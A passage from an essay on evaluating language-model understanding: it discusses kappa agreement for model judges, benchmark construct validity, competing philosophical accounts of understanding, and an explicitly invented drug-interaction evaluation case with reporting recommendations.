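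> pₑ = 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.7048
>
> κ = (0.80 − 0.7048) / (1 − 0.7048) = 0.0952 / 0.2952 ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the second judge had said yes to every reply without reading any, the two judges would have agreed 82% of the time, and kappa would have been 0.

Real model judges show similar gaps. One healthcare study in the review by Li and colleagues reported 80% agreement with human raters but a kappa of only 0.59. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on a common set of comparisons and found about 85% agreement with people but a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain all of that gap. If the three verdicts (A, B or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about one-third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85%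 leaves out every case that people called a tie, so the judges were probably bad at recognizing ties.

An overall kappa can also hide low agreement on particular criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), several models voted on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The vote matched the human consensus with a kappa of 0.74, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. Agreement also depends on whether the judge has to match any one expert or the majority. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

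Agreement between people is a sensible standard for model judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average agreement (kappa) of 0.80 between pairs of people and compared 54 model judges with that figure. Of the 36 whose scores correlated well with people's, only 27 also passed the agreement comparison. Correlation is a weaker requirement because a judge that always gives one point more than the experts correlates with them perfectly but never agrees with them.

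A judge can also be consistent and still judge badly. Qwen 3 8B, one of the models Norman and colleagues tested, nearly always repeated its verdicts. But it favored answers in one position about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared in both positions. Norman and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the answers, judging everything at least three times, and checking the judge on at least two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

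The meaning of low agreement depends on whether understanding is more like color or taste. If it is like color, a low kappa among pharmacists suggests that some of them, or the judging conditions, are unsuitable. If it is like taste, each pharmacist may be right by her own standard, and averaging their verdicts would hide those standards.

### What a test measures

Construct validity is how well a test measures the capacity it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence that they measured the right thing, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used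 complete real-world tasks.

The contested definitions matter most in evaluation design. If the designers of a reasoning test don't say whether recalling a memorized answer counts as reasoning, nobody can tell whether the test measures reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest that designers who can't agree on how to define a capacity should at least state what it excludes.

Even a well-defined test can have unrepresentative questions. AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle awkward numbers. Models also did noticeably worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, probably because they had seen the originals in training.

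Researchers can check a test by comparing its scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of the same capacity should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores for other capacities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a drug-interaction test correlated as strongly with their reading scores as with their scores on another drug-interaction test, the test might mainly measure reading.

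These checks are most useful to a functionalist, who wants to know how far a score generalizes to the wider ability. Someone with a mechanistic account also needs a reason to think that only the right mechanism could produce the score. On the transparency model, a test is valid if it predicts what suitable judges would say, so a test that covered pharmacology perfectly would still be invalid if it failed to predict their judgments.

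Chen and colleagues offer a procedure for making such assumptions explicit. It has five steps:

1. **Specify the system.** It could be a whole type of model or just one, with or without tools and human help.
2. **Specify the target.** It may be only part of a subject.
3. **Say what understanding is taken to be.** This includes any requirement about the system's history or its subjective experience.
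4. **Compare the claim with the evidence.** If the evidence is of the wrong kind, or covers less than the claim does, narrow the claim or collect more evidence.
5. **State whether the system understands the target.**

The fourth step prevents the common mistake of assuming that a test score implies the same abilities in a model as in a person. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A law graduate with that score usually has some experience and can handle unfamiliar cases, but someone would have to check whether the same is true of a model.

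Chen and colleagues classify Turing's test as a measure of performance, so their third step doesn't include Proudfoot's reading of it. Anyone who holds a response-dependent account would have to add that reading to the step and use it to specify which judges count and what those judges may know.

### Does the model understand drug interactions?

Many drug combinations are dangerous because one drug blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down the other. For example, the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks an enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, which can then build up to harmful levels. Someone who knows this mechanism can often predict what will happen with two drugs she has never seen combined.

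Suppose a company says its model understands drug interactions, and an evaluation produces the following results. The numbers in this example are invented.

- Fifty pharmacists each talk to the model for an hour, and 41 of them say that it understands drug interactions.
- The model gets 96% of questions right for familiar pairs of drugs, and 58% for pairs whose interaction isn't described in its training data.
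- Researchers find an internal feature that represents a liver enzyme. When they alter it, the model changes 30% of its answers about drugs that share the enzyme.

The system is the trained model without access to a drug database. The target is less clear, because "drug interactions" could mean the pairs of drugs known to be dangerous together or the principles that explain those interactions.

**On the transparency model**, the language model understands drug interactions if these pharmacists are suitable judges and an hour's conversation is a suitable condition. The test scores and the altered feature don't matter unless the judges are meant to see them. A defender of this view would still need a rule for disagreement, since nine of the 50 pharmacists said no. The share of all similar pharmacists who would say yes is plausibly between about 69% and 90%, which is a clear majority but well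 short of the near-unanimity we expect about whether a tomato is red. The defender would also want to know whether the pharmacists judged independently and whether a second panel would agree. Kappa can't be used to measure agreement yet, because the same judges would have to assess many cases. The organizers could have them assess several models or many individual answers.

**On the reference-fixing model**, the pharmacists' verdict is a reason to provisionally count the language model as understanding drug interactions. Whether it actually understands them depends on whether it shares the relevant property with people who do. The 30% result bears on this, but someone would first have to find out what that property is, perhaps by studying how good pharmacists work out an unfamiliar case.

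**An interpretivist** would look for the set of beliefs that makes the best sense of everything the model writes. If the model believed that the two drugs in a new pair compete for one enzyme, and knew what follows from that, it should usually get the pair right. Because it scores only 58%, it's more accurate to interpret it as believing many separate facts about particular pairs. She would say that it knows many interactions but has at best a weak grasp of why they happen. She would also want to see the model's wrong answers, because they might fit a coherent but mistaken theory, such as one that confuses drugs that block the enzyme with drugs that speed it up.

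**A functionalist** would probably say that the model reliably answers questions about familiar drug interactions but doesn't understand drug interactions in general. How confident she should be depends on how easy the questions are to guess. If the model had to say whether each of 200 new pairs interacts, and half of them do, guessing would score 50%. The model's 58% would then be 116 correct answers, with a margin of error from about 51% to 65%, so it might hardly be better than guessing. If it had to choose between four equally likely effects, guessing would score only 25%, and 58% would show considerable ability. She would also want pharmacists to take the same test without reference books. If they scored 60%, she would find it hard to say that they understand drug interactions and the model doesn't.

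Another test would show whether the model lacks an ability or only some facts. The examiners could state in each question which enzyme breaks down each drug and which drug blocks that enzyme. If the score then rose from 58% to 90%, the model could apply the principle but hadn't known enough about the drugs. If the score stayed at 58%, the model would seem unable to apply the principle.

**On a mechanistic account**, altering the feature provides the most direct evidence, but the 30% figure is hard to interpret alone. Suppose the researchers looked at 200 relevant answers, half about familiar pairs and half about new ones, and 60 changed. If 50 of those 60 were about new pairs, the model uses its representation of the enzyme mainly where it can't have memorized the answer. If only 5 were, it probably relies on something else when a pair is unfamiliar. The researchers should also check that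 the answers change in the way the altered enzyme would predict, and that altering an unrelated feature by the same amount has much less effect. The model could still have used the enzyme in the other 70% of answers, because it may represent the enzyme in several places. For now, someone with a mechanistic account could say that the model has part of the right mechanism and uses it some of the time.

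### If the pharmacists see the 58% first

Now suppose the organizers repeat the study with the same model and 50 similar pharmacists, but tell the pharmacists the model's score on new pairs before the conversation. This time only 15 say that the model understands drug interactions.

On a functionalist or mechanistic account, the language model understands exactly as much as before. The second panel is better informed, but its verdict adds less to the evidence. An evaluator who already has the 58% score is partly counting the same result twice if she treats the second panel's doubts as a separate finding. She learns more from pharmacists who haven't seen the score, because they may notice something the test missed. The same is true on the reference-fixing model, although there the lower vote might persuade people not to count the language model as understanding, even provisionally.

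An interpretivist has more reason to prefer the second panel, because a good interpreter considers all the relevant behavior. On Curry's version, the score could change a pharmacist's verdict without changing her idea of what understanding drug interactions involves. The 15 who still say yes may have a less demanding idea, on which knowing the common interactions is enough. The organizers could find out by asking them what the model would have to get wrong to change their minds.

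The change causes the most trouble for the transparency model. A defender has to say which conditions are suitable, and the language model counts as understanding under one choice but not the other. If she prefers the better-informed panel, she has the same problem as with the fully informed lawyers, since most of these pharmacists would probably just be reporting what the 58% shows.

### What the report should state

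On any of these views, an evaluation report should identify the exact version of the model, its instructions and any tools it could use. It should say which part of the subject the claim covers, how many judges or questions there were, and how uncertain the results are. It should also say whether the developer trained the model on similar questions or on approval from similar judges. The report should keep the results separate, because the average of 82%, 96%, 58% and 30%, which is 66.5%, doesn't measure understanding on any of the views.

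The rest depends on what the evaluators think understanding is. The last column gives the strongest conclusion that the invented results could support in each kind of report, before the pharmacists saw any scores.

| Account | What the report should also state | Conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency model | Who the judges were, why they count as suitable, what they saw, how they differed, and what share had to say yes | "The model understands drug interactions, because 41 of 50 suitable judges said so after an hour's conversation." |
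| Reference-fixing model | Which clear cases of understanding serve as the standard, what they are thought to have in common, and what finding would reverse the verdict | "We provisionally count the model as understanding drug interactions." |
| Interpretivism | Which beliefs the interpretation attributes, how well it predicts new answers, where it fails, and whose idea of understanding it uses | "The model has many correct beliefs about particular pairs but no stable grasp of the principles." |
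| Functionalist account | Which abilities count, how the examiners chose the questions, and how guessing and human experts would score | "The model is reliable on familiar pairs, but we can't say that it understands new ones." |
| Mechanistic account | Which mechanism counts and why, what the researchers altered, which answers changed and in what direction, and how much of the model they could not explain | "The model represents a shared liver enzyme and uses it for some answers." |
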